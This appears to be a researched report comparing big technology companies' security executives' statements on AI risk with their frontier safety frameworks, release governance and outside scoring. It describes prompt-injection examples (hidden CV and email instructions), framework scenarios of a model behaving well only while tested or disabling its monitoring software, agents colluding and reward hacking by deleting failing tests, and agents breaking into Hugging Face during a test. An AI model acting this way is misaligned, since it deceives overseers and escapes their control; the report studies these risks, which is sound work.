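# What big technology companies' security executives say about AI risk, and how it compares with what their companies do

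## Who speaks for security, and how their words can be checked

In 2025 and 2026 the security executives of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and similar firms spoke often about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), in blog posts, interviews, testimony, accounts of incidents and open letters. They see attacks and internal systems that outsiders never see. Their employers also build AI models, rent out the computers that run them and sell products that defend against attackers who use AI, so almost any view they express about AI risk has some commercial consequence for their employer.

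To compare what security executives say with what their companies do, a reader needs to know each speaker's job, the kind of risk the speaker means, and what would happen to the speaker if the statement were false.

### Three jobs that share a headline

The chief information security officer (CISO), or at some firms the chief security officer (CSO), protects the company's own networks, staff accounts, data and code. At Microsoft, Global CISO Igor Tsyganskiy has split even this job, putting one deputy in charge of core infrastructure, corporate applications and security for mergers and acquisitions, and another in charge of operations and compliance, SecurityWeek reported in *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense*.

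Someone else runs the division that sells Microsoft's security products. In February 2026 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that Hayete Gallot would return from Google Cloud as executive vice president for security. Nadella (2026), in *Updates in two of our core priorities*, made her team "accountable for our security product rhythms" and cited product adoption and customer growth as signs of momentum. A Microsoft spokesperson spoke of "our security business" in CRN's *Microsoft Hires Ex-Google Cloud President Hayete Gallot As New Security Chief*, although the headline suggests someone who keeps intruders out of Microsoft.

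Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, criticised Gallot's appointment. In *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, Uren (2026) feared that the company's goal was now "not to make secure products, so much as to sell security products." His opinion rests on one memo and one change of personnel, and he overstates it a little, since Nadella also called the work "mission critical" and credited Gallot's predecessor, Charlie Bell, with rallying the company behind its internal security programme. But Uren is right to distinguish between making products secure and selling security products. The two posts are also connected, as SecurityWeek reported that Bell replaced the previous CISO with Tsyganskiy in an earlier shake-up.

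The head of security engineering or threat intelligence holds a third kind of job. Security engineers build protections into products, and threat intelligence analysts track attackers and report on their activity. One person can hold more than one of these jobs. According to Microsoft's profiles of its deputy CISOs, Igor Sakhnov runs engineering for identity (the systems that control who can log in) and has also been a deputy CISO since April 2024, while Mark Russinovich is both chief technology officer and deputy CISO of Azure, the company's cloud.

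At a 2025 panel in Las Vegas, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, brought together speakers with different security roles. Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy* described them only as AWS "security leaders." Gee Rittenhouse runs security services, which AWS sells. Amy Herzog, the CISO, advised keeping credentials short-lived and narrow. Neha Rungta, who directs applied science, pointed the audience to a newly launched AWS product. Their advice may all be good, but the speakers differ in what, if anything, they have to sell.

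None of these jobs automatically includes the power to decide whether the company releases an AI model. In his memo, Nadella puts Gallot in charge of a product business and does not mention model releases. A CISO might be able to veto a release, might only take part in the discussion, or might have no role in the decision. To find out which, readers can check the company's frontier safety framework, its published policy on dangerous model capabilities.

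### Attacks, accidents and the case that is both

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the systems they connect to, from attack, theft and misuse. For example, a thief might copy the file of learned numbers that makes up a model. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems themselves, including harm from a model that no attacker has tampered with, such as a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous medical advice because its training data was poor.

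*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent, using the example of a message sent from Alice to Bob. Noise may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob recomputes it to see whether anything changed. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and attaches a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Likewise, a company can test thoroughly for accidents without learning whether its systems would withstand an attack.

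People use "safety" to mean different things, so an executive's meaning can be unclear if they don't define the word. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counted malicious use as a safety matter. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) treats safety and security as different objectives that often need different expertise, with security frequently a precondition of safety.

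Some cases involve both safety and security. Rungta asked her audience how large a refund they would let a customer-service agent approve on its own, offering $100 and $200 as examples. If a company sets the limit at $200, an agent told to keep customers happy might settle a $4,000 complaint with twenty refunds of $200. Nobody hacked anything, and the agent misused access that the company had granted properly, so by the intent rule this is purely a safety failure. But the people who set permissions and watch logs work in security, and Rittenhouse told the same panel that an independent agent "really does look like a potential insider threat." The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also puts accidental harm from misaligned agents within agent security. So a security executive who talks about AI agents is now talking about AI safety too, whether or not that executive has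 authority over it.

### The technical terms

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, accounts and data to carry out tasks with little step-by-step human direction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both specify "little to no human oversight." Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) says there is no settled definition and requires only that the system use external tools to pursue a user's goals. By that looser definition, a chatbot that checks a calendar is an agent, so a claim about "our agents" can cover anything from such a chatbot to a system that works with almost no human oversight.

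A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power and predicts that the boundary will move. A promise about frontier models made in early 2025 therefore covers different systems by late 2026, even if its wording stays the same.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. Databases once had a similar weakness to commands typed into web forms, which engineers fixed by marking user input so that the database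 never runs it as a command. A language model has no such marking and predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the instructions and the CV. David C concludes that developers may never fully fix this weakness, and he warns buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" it, a warning that is useful when reading product announcements.

Two older rules limit the damage. Least privilege gives a user or program only the access its task requires. SNIA's *least privilege*, a dictionary entry from the storage industry, limits users to the access they need for "their official duties." Zero trust verifies every request for access and assumes that a breach may already have happened. The formal definition in *Zero Trust*, from the US standards institute NIST, applies least privilege to each access decision.

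The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a stranger's email containing hidden text that directs the user's email agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them. The attack requires private data, untrusted content and a way to send something out. Under least privilege, an agent that only summarises mail cannot send it. Zero trust adds a check each time an agent tries to send mail, even if it has permission. Neither rule fully settles the refund case, because the agent had permission for all twenty refunds. Someone has to watch the pattern of refunds to catch the problem, which is why Rittenhouse argued for monitoring behaviour.

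### What it costs to be wrong

Economists call talk cheap when it does not directly change anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such talk can still convey information, using the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco initially considers both equally likely. In each cell below, the first number is Sally's payoff and the second is Rayco's.

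| Sally's true ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low, and the demanding job would stress her | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low, but she wants the demanding job anyway | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the wrong job would make a low-ability Sally miserable, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. If she wants the demanding job even so, perhaps because it pays better, every Sally claims high ability and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. It has to rely on its starting odds. On average, the demanding job is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to Rayco and the undemanding one 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it gives every Sally the undemanding job, and the able, honest Sally loses out too. A company with a real testing programme is in her position whenever a rival without one can make the same claims.

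According to Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*), talk carries no information when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. Security warnings usually carry some information, because the speaker's motives are mixed. A cloud provider does not want its customers breached, but it may profit if they worry somewhat more than the facts warrant. Farrell and Rabin describe such motives with an older model in which a worker, Sally, has ability *t* and wants an employer, Rayco, to believe it is *t* + *b*. Rayco cannot trust an exact figure, because she will inflate it. It can trust broad categories, as long as claiming the next category up would land her in a job she cannot do. The larger *b* is, the broader the categories must be. By this logic, a vendor's claim that "attacks are rising" deserves more belief than a claim that "attacks rose 43%", unless the vendor shows the data.

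Honest speakers can make their words more credible by sending costly signals. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defined these in October 2023 as statements or actions that carry a political, reputational or monetary penalty if the sender fails to follow through. A company can publicly promise to test its models, pay up front for test facilities, accept outside verification with costs that recur every year, or invest in more interpretable models and perhaps recover the cost later. But a company can break a public promise without penalty if nobody can find out.

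How do the usual kinds of statement compare?

- A product announcement is close to pure cheap talk. Everyone knows its purpose, and a US court may dismiss the vaguer sentences as puffery, talk too promotional for a reasonable investor to rely on.
- An interview exposes the speaker to follow-up questions and to a journalist who can print the contrary evidence. Many interviews contain neither.
- Testimony raises the personal stakes, because a witness who knowingly lies under oath commits a crime. The law punishes the lie, though, and not the vague answer, and lawyers prepare witnesses accordingly.
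- An incident statement, a company's account of a breach or a failed test, describes events that other people may have recorded. A victim or an outside investigator can contradict it. The company still chooses when to speak, so the disclosure lag, the time between learning of an incident and telling the public, is itself evidence.
- A joint letter spreads the cost across its signatories, who must agree on wording that embarrasses none of them. It gets expensive only where signatories promise to do something themselves.

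This ranking is rough. A product announcement with a dated, specific claim can expose a company more than an hour of hopeful testimony.

### Four questions and an invented sentence

The same four questions apply to every statement, whoever makes it:

1. Whose risk does it describe: the threat from attackers, the customers' exposure, or the company's own models and systems?
2. What does the speaker's company gain if people believe it?
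3. What can an outsider check?
4. Does the evidence show a match, a partial match, a gap, or nothing checkable?

A CISO might say, "We test every model before release." If people believe this claim about the company's own risk, customers buy and regulators relax. The company wants both whether or not the claim is true, so the claim alone should persuade nobody.

Outsiders can check less than it seems when a company says it evaluates every model before release. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts assessments of performance as evaluations, alongside assessments of vulnerability and potential impact, so a test of coding skill would be enough to make the statement true. It defines release as making a model available for others, so the promise doesn't cover a model that only the company's own staff use, even if they run it for six months. It is also unclear whether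 "every model" includes minor updates. The promise leaves out what happens when a model fails, which is what most listeners care about, so a company could release every model whatever the test results and still be telling the truth.

Suppose a chief information security officer (CISO) says the company tests every model before launch, and the company released ten models last year. The claim can be checked against the model cards, which are the developer's descriptions of each model's purpose, performance and safety features. If all ten cards include test results dated before launch, the claim matches the company's own account, though an independent audit would be stronger evidence. If eight cards include such results and two models have none, the match is partial. If even one card shows that testing began a week after launch, there is a gap, because the CISO said "every." If the company publishes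 no cards or other records, the claim can't be checked.

### When the public record is empty

Companies have decent reasons to keep security practices private, since attackers also read model cards, so "nothing checkable" doesn't necessarily mean "gap." CSET lists the tension between transparency and security among the costs of signalling. Arrangements for producing public evidence are also limited. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Those figures describe governments, not firms, but firms with no duty to report often won't.

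A company's silence about some work is stronger evidence that it doesn't do the work when companies that do it usually publish. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company tests its models, and that a company that doesn't test publishes no results. If nine in ten companies that test also publish, silence lowers the chance that this one tests to about 9% (0.05 out of 0.55). If only two in ten publish, silence lowers it only to about 44% (0.40 out of 0.90). These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real disclosures. A missing model card is a bad sign where rivals routinely publish them, but a missing description of who inside the company can reach the model files is hardly evidence of anything, since even a careful company might not publish one.

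Farrell and Rabin also give an example in which silence reveals nothing. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She earns 2 if she tells Rayco and it hires her for that task, but 3 if it hires her as a manager without knowing. She therefore keeps quiet whichever task it is, and Rayco can't infer the task from her silence. Likewise, if a company's lawyers would withhold good and bad test results alike, outsiders can't infer the results from its silence.

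## Written safety commitments and who decides at Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have each published a frontier safety framework, a document in which a company can tell outsiders who has the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, compares twelve developers, including these four. Of the four, only Amazon gives a security executive a role in the release procedure. Its chief security officer receives a report when a model passes a danger threshold, but Amazon doesn't say whether that officer can block the release.

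Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February, and the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, the lab that builds Google's models, dates from April. Meta announced its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the renamed second version of an existing policy, together with a safety report on its model Muse Spark. Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and promised to revisit it at least once a year. An Amazon team, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), still used it in January 2026 to evaluate the company's Nova 2.0 Lite model. No newer public version seems to exist, but Amazon may have kept its promise by revisiting the text and leaving it unchanged.

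### Four lists of dangers

In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Weights are a model's learned numbers. Red teams are testers who act as attackers.

| | Microsoft | Google DeepMind | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities covered | CBRN, cyberattack, advanced autonomy, loss of control, harmful manipulation | CBRN, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | CBRN, cyberattack, automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control |
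| Loss of control | Listed, with no threshold yet | Yes, with a threshold | No | Yes, as failure of testing or monitoring |
| Trigger for action | "High" or "critical" rating | Model reaches a "tracked" or "critical" capability level | Model reaches a critical capability threshold | "High" or "critical" rating |
| Action promised | Cut risk to medium or low before release; pause if that fails | Release only when remaining risk is acceptable | No public release without adequate safeguards | Cut risk to moderate or lower before release |
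| Protection of weights | Encryption, restricted access, simulated theft; stricter measures at "critical" | Graded security levels, with exceptions | Encryption, hardware tokens, small permission groups | Heightened access controls |
| Outside review | Qualified third parties, as the risk warrants | External experts where appropriate | Outside red teams | External experts where appropriate |
| Who decides on release | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | "Senior leadership" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
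| Security executive's stated role | None | None | Receives reports of crossed thresholds | None |

The row on loss of control doesn't show how much the companies' commitments differ. Microsoft added the subject in February 2026 and defines it as a model's ability to undermine human control until nobody can reliably direct it, change it or shut it down. Microsoft publishes a scale from low to critical for weapons, cyberattack and autonomy, but not for loss of control, where it says it is still researching how to test for the risk and how much of it to accept. Readers therefore can't tell what test result would make Microsoft hold back a model because of this risk.

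Google DeepMind sets a threshold that a model reaches when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. From then on, Google promises periodic assessments that also cover risky uses by its own staff. Meta starts from the controls and asks how they might fail. In one of its scenarios, a model recognises a test and behaves well only while the test lasts, so the results don't predict its later behaviour. In another, a model disables the software monitoring it.

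Amazon leaves all this out. Its thresholds cover what people could do with a model "if misused", plus the automation of AI research, which Amazon treats mainly as something that could make the other dangers grow faster. Its framework is therefore mostly about AI security, while the others also cover AI safety. Amazon's framework is the closest to ordinary security work and is also the one that mentions the chief security officer, and these two facts may be connected.

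Amazon, Google and Meta all set cyber thresholds, but the thresholds differ. A hypothetical model might find a new flaw in popular software that would take a team of experts a week to find, then help someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking exploit it automatically. If the flaw is valuable and the model can do this repeatedly, it probably crosses Amazon's threshold, which concerns help of that kind to a "moderately skilled actor." It would not meet Meta's scenario for newly discovered flaws, which requires flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find on average, though it might fit another of Meta's cyber scenarios. Google's threshold depends on whether the help adds expected harm "at severe scale," which careful people could judge differently. So when executives at two of these companies each say that a model stayed below their company's cyber threshold, they are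 making different claims.

### One model's path through Microsoft's framework

Microsoft describes its procedure in enough detail to follow. Suppose it trains a model that turns out to be very good at writing software.

Microsoft first screens a model with general benchmarks for reasoning, planning, tool use, software engineering and similar skills. It does this during and after the main training, after later rounds of training and before deployment, then at least every six months. It picks benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every model passes gives no warning. The invented model does well enough on software engineering to need a closer look.

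In the deeper assessment, testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker would. They may fine-tune it for the task, connect it to tools or run several copies together. They find that it would meaningfully help a low-to-medium-skilled person mount a destructive attack on a power grid, which makes its rating "high." If it had only helped an unskilled person with parts of a phishing campaign, the rating would be "medium" and Microsoft could deploy it under its ordinary rules.

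Microsoft must then protect the weights against most criminal groups and against insiders by encrypting them, restricting who can reach them and having a red team try to steal them. It must also make the released model refuse dangerous requests, and watch for abuse. Testers then rate the model again. If these safeguards can't bring the rating down to medium or low, Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment until its methods improve.

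If the second rating is low enough, staff send the results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates. In the recommendation, staff must argue that the safeguards are adequate, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can deploy the model securely using the documentation provided. The officers make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, which is sensible because careless testing is the easiest way to get a low rating.

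The word "meaningful" helps determine whether a model is rated medium or high, and that rating decides whether it gets the extra review, but Microsoft attaches no number to the word. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science of testing is young. That is a fair point, but flexibility also helps a company that wants to launch a model soon.

The framework also seems to exclude other companies' models that Microsoft sells unchanged, which matters for a cloud company. Those models appear to fall under Microsoft's broader AI rules instead. Microsoft writes that the framework governs its own frontier development. The framework extends the screening to another developer's model when Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, so the screening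 starts at about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

### Who can say no

Microsoft doesn't say which executive officers decide on releases. Its security executive could be one of them or a delegate, but has no stated role in releases in the company's public text. The only officer Microsoft names by title is the Chief Responsible AI Officer, who reviews changes to the framework. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process that verifies before release that teams have dealt with the risks. The Secure Future Initiative, the company's internal security programme, is a separate effort.

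Google discloses less about who decides. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases a model that has reached a threshold. The framework's governance section is three sentences long and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but not security. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new thresholds and stricter security level but called the governance section thin and saw limited external accountability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear which body inside Google could halt a deployment independently of the executive leadership.

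At Amazon, the team that runs the tests must report any crossed threshold to senior leadership. The report goes to the senior vice president in charge of building the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards, approves them and makes what Amazon calls a "go/no-go decision." The natural reading is that the three recipients belong to the senior leadership that decides, which would give the chief security officer something like a vote. But Amazon doesn't list who else takes part, how the group settles a disagreement, or whether one objection is enough. The executive whose team built the model is in the group too. And below the threshold, the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the chief security officer anything. (This is the officer for Amazon as a whole, a different job from Amy Herzog's at AWS.)

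Meta is the clearest about who decides. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk make nearly all the decisions, including rating a model's danger before safeguards. According to one passage, either of them may approve deployment. According to another, the Director needs the Chief AI Officer's approval, so the Chief AI Officer presumably has the last word. Security is one of several disciplines that "could" take part in the risk assessment, so its role is advisory and optional.

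More surprisingly, Meta has the same two officers oversee the tighter access controls on the weights of a model rated critical, although protecting weights from theft is security work. Meta's security staff surely do much of that work, but the framework gives the oversight to the AI side. Employees' reports that Meta has broken the framework also go to these two officers, along with an internal governance team, so an employee with a complaint about the Chief AI Officer might want to report it elsewhere.

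None of the four gives an outsider a vote either. At Microsoft, experts independent of the team that built the model decide whether to bring in a third party. That third party may get access to the model or may only review Microsoft's tests. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Microsoft works on evaluation with government institutes in the US, Australia, Singapore and the UK, and has formed a red-team alliance with 18 universities. None of those arrangements, as reported, lets a partner stop a launch.

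No security executive at the four companies has a publicly stated veto over releasing a model, though some may have one that isn't public. A CISO may sit on Google's unnamed body, and someone who controls the servers can probably delay a launch without written authority to do so. Still, a security executive who assures the public that the company won't release a dangerous model is talking about a decision that the published documents give to someone else or, at Amazon, to a group in which the executive's influence is unknown.

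### Exits in the wording

Each promise has conditions, some of them broad. Google DeepMind bases its protection of model weights on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, in which higher levels are meant to stop more capable thieves. Google recommends "level 2+" for models that reach its thresholds on weapons, cyberattack or manipulation. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. These recommendations are for the whole field, and Google writes that the field must take on level 4 as a whole. Google may accept lower security for its own models if that level matches what other companies apply to similar models.

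Google allows a similar comparison when it judges whether a model is safe to release. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's model adds less danger, and the company may count that in favour of release. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, because an attacker who can already use the rival's model gains little from Google's. But if every company reasons this way, each may weaken its safeguards because the others have, while still following its own framework.

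Meta promises tighter control of a critical-risk model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable." The commercial condition is odd for a model that Meta itself believes could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta also considers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic and impossible today without general-purpose AI, and whose harm is either immediate or beyond remedy. This may exclude harms that build up slowly, which Meta says other company processes handle.

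Amazon's central promise is to hold back a model from public deployment if it crosses a threshold. The promise doesn't cover models that only Amazon's own staff use, although Amazon also tests models during training. Google and Meta go further on internal use. Google requires a review of the riskiest internal uses once a model reaches Google's thresholds for automated AI research or loss of control. Meta plans to write reports on internal use and summarise them for the authorities "as appropriate."

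The Future of Life Institute concluded that Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Microsoft still commits to pausing if it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" a risk, with no condition about what rivals do. This is the firmest commitment in the four documents, though Microsoft itself decides when a risk meets that standard.

### What outsiders require

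The strongest outside pressure so far comes from Europe. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories agree to write a safety framework, assess severe risks before release, protect model weights and report serious incidents. Microsoft, Google and Amazon signed. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show compliance another way.

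The code has changed what companies write. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft's first framework lacked the last two. The new version's change log lists both additions under an update that followed the code and new laws in New York and California. Google DeepMind now states that it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", which is nearly the code's wording. Google could satisfy a regulator with a detailed chart of those responsibilities without publishing the chart.

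Amazon also signed the code, but its public framework still doesn't cover loss of control or manipulation. This doesn't establish a gap between what Amazon promised and what it does, because the framework is older than the code and Amazon may have a newer version that outsiders can't see. Signatories send their full documents to the EU's AI Office, which doesn't have to publish them. Meta refused to sign the code, but it wrote one of the more developed treatments of loss of control.

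American states have started to require AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's law requires developers of advanced AI to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, and extends whistleblower protections. State laws against false statements about AI risk can also apply to a published framework. Voluntary reporting adds less. Amazon's and Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submissions, both made under a G7 scheme, take their definitions of severe risk from the companies' own frameworks, so they are hardly independent sources.

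The newest commitment is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the signatories alongside President Trump as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but not Microsoft or Amazon. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Of the four companies, Google has therefore accepted both the European code and the accord, Microsoft and Amazon only the code, and Meta only the accord. The absence of Microsoft's and Amazon's signatures a week after the ceremony is weak evidence about safety at either company.

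### What independent scorers found

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, including all four discussed here, made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden administration. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

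The companies scored far worse on the commitment to protect model weights, which is the one closest to a security executive's daily job. The average score was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, meaning they had shown the public nothing that earned a point, and the other five averaged about 54%.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. The index covers Google DeepMind and Meta but not Microsoft or Amazon, because it focuses on companies with the most capable models, which it identifies partly from a public leaderboard. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies. Google DeepMind and Meta both responded. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades within each area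 and then averaged the areas, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

| Area | Google DeepMind | Meta | Best grade of any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C | C- | B- |
| Existential safety | D | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C- | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | B- | D+ | B+ |
| Overall | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | C+ (2.66) |

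Meta's grade comes closest to Google's on the written framework and falls well below it on information sharing and current harms. The panel also recommended independent audits of Google and a way to audit Meta's framework. The two companies have since accepted roughly that in the accord.

The index has its own bias. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A company could reasonably decline to endorse that statement and still run its models safely. Each expert also chose how to weight the indicators, so two experts could read the same evidence and differ by a full grade without either making a mistake.

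A more serious objection is that scores like these measure what companies publish, not what they do. This is largely correct for the protection of model weights. Wang and her colleagues scored disclosure, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets zero. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't assess what companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Scores can therefore be too low for careful companies that disclose little and too high for careless ones that write well.

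The objection is weaker against the index's grade for current harms, which draws on benchmarks of how the models behave. A company can't raise those results by publishing a longer policy. The objection is also weaker where the promise was to publish something. Meta undertook to publish a report with each major release, and it did so for two models with its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* and *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which both describe the release decision and weight security. Amazon promised to publish safety evaluations in connection with launches, and Krishna and colleagues followed an earlier report on the Nova Premier model with theirs on Nova 2.0 Lite.

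The need for secrecy does not fully excuse a score of zero on protecting model weights. Amazon says publicly that it encrypts model data, requires engineers to log in with hardware tokens and limits access through permission groups that it audits regularly. Disclosing this does not show an attacker how to get in, and other companies could disclose as much. But 11 of the 16 companies score zero, so the score does little to distinguish companies with weak security from those that don't disclose their measures. The accord's outside auditors could make that distinction at Google and Meta if they are allowed to examine how the companies protect their weights.

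## Microsoft's warning that frontier models cannot be trusted

Two successive heads of security at Microsoft have given customers quite different advice about trusting the AI models they use. The head of security has no stated role in deciding which models the company releases. In November 2025, Charlie Bell wrote in *Beware of double agents* that companies could still manage AI agents effectively with established security principles. On 19 October 2026, his successor, Hayete Gallot, published *Securing the agentic insider*, in which Business Today quotes her as writing, "Unfortunately, frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted." Microsoft announced new tools for supervising agents the same day.

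### From double agents to insiders

Bell worried mainly about what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its broad permissions. For example, an agent might follow hidden instructions in an email. Bell proposed two defences, containment and alignment. Containment means giving each agent only the access its role needs, monitoring everything it does, and keeping out any agent that nobody can monitor. Bell used "alignment" to mean holding the agent to its purpose through its instructions and through a model trained to resist corruption. He described both as part of zero trust and wrote that successful organisations would treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat."

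Over the following months, Microsoft mostly described the risk as coming from attackers. In *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era* (2025), written for its Ignite conference two weeks after Bell's post, the company asked how customers could ensure that agents "are not double agents." The following February, it warned in *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) that "bad actors" might exploit agents' access. Sakhnov, one of its deputy CISOs, had already written in *Securing and governing the rise of autonomous agents* that agents can drift off task through plain error as well as manipulation.

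By October 2026 the main worry had become how agents themselves behave. On 10 October Satya Nadella published an essay urging companies to treat models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Nine days later Gallot wrote that agents "will collaborate and collude with other agents" to pursue their goals, even when no attacker has taken control of them.

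| | Bell, November 2025 | Gallot, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Attackers manipulate an agent that has broad access | The agent acts in ways nobody intended |
| Can customers rely on the model's training? | Partly, if the training teaches it to resist corruption | No, whoever built it |
| Controls | Identity, owner, least privilege, monitoring | Identity, changing permissions, risk scores, monitoring |
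| Who does the watching | Not specified | Guardian Agents, under rules that people set |
| Name for agents | "Teammate" | "Agentic insiders" |

The controls changed less than the headlines suggest, since Bell had also told companies not to trust agents blindly. The large change concerns alignment, which was half of Bell's approach. According to Clubic's *Pour le patron de Microsoft, l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite noire*, Nadella's essay sets alignment aside and proposes engineering around the model. Readers of Gallot, unlike readers of Bell, could not reasonably hope to gain any safety by choosing a well-trained model.

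Microsoft had reasons besides sales to change its mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* (Mijares Torres, 2026) discusses Nadella's essay in the context of a series of such disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The insider comparison also predates Microsoft's use of it, so Microsoft did not invent it to launch a product. An insider is usually defined as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. In January 2025, RUSI, a British defence think tank, replaced "person" with "entity" in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*. In April 2025, *I'm Sorry Dave* said that hardly anyone was thinking seriously about trusted AI insiders. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, urged the US government to adapt its insider-risk measures to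 AI in *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk*.

### Gallot's argument, premise by premise

Laid out in order, Gallot's case runs like this:

1. Companies have deployed agents in large and growing numbers, often with more access than they need.
2. Developers train models to get results, which often leads to reward hacking, and don't optimise them for an organisation's norms or judgement.
3. Agents are therefore unpredictable, and may work together towards a goal in ways that nobody intended or asked for.
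4. So a company should treat its agents as insiders and keep its controls outside the model.
5. Because the agents are fast and numerous, other AI agents should supervise them continuously.

The evidence that agents are numerous comes largely from Microsoft. Bell's forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028 came from a research note that Microsoft sponsored, and "agent" has no settled definition. According to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, the company's 2026 Digital Defense Report describes agents that keep their access after their original purpose has ended. Outsiders can't check how common this is. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, since one agent with access to the payroll can do a lot of damage.

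Reward hacking means finding a way to score well in training without doing what the trainers wanted. For example, a coding model that is rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to delete the failing tests. The part of the premise about reward hacking is sound, but the part about norms needs a qualification. Developers do train models in general norms, such as refusing to help with crimes, but a general-purpose model doesn't learn a particular firm's rules, such as never paying a supplier before two people have signed the invoice.

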